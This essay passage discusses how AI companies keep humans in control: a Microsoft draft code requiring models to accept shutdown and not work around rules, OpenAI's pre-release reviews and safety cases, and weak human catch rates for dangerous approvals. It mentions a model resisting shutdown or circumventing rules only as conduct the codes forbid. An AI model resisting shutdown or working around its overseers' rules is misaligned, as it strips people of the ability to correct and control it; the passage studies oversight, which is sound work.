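AI companies are now writing down where people must stay in charge. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code aims to keep humans in "meaningful control". It bans certain actions, and Microsoft is asking for feedback on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

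These are mostly demands on the model. They would make a person's refusal effective, which is essential, but they wouldn't make the person more likely to refuse the right things. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had complete control over the dangerous command, and 86% of them approved it.

OpenAI's requirements concern larger decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of their most advanced models that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear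 power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

Reviews of this kind require much more of an approver than a permission prompt does, and they are rare enough that people can take days over each. But a safety case is an argument for going ahead, and the developer that writes it usually wants to, so its readers need some of what Epoch's researchers had, such as the raw logs and the results omitted from the summary.

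Neither company appears to have published a catch rate for the people who give these approvals. Microsoft could measure one for routine approvals by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did. OpenAI would find it harder to do the same for decisions about whole models, because it makes so few of them. If it planted a serious flaw in each of ten practice safety cases and the reviewers found six, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.
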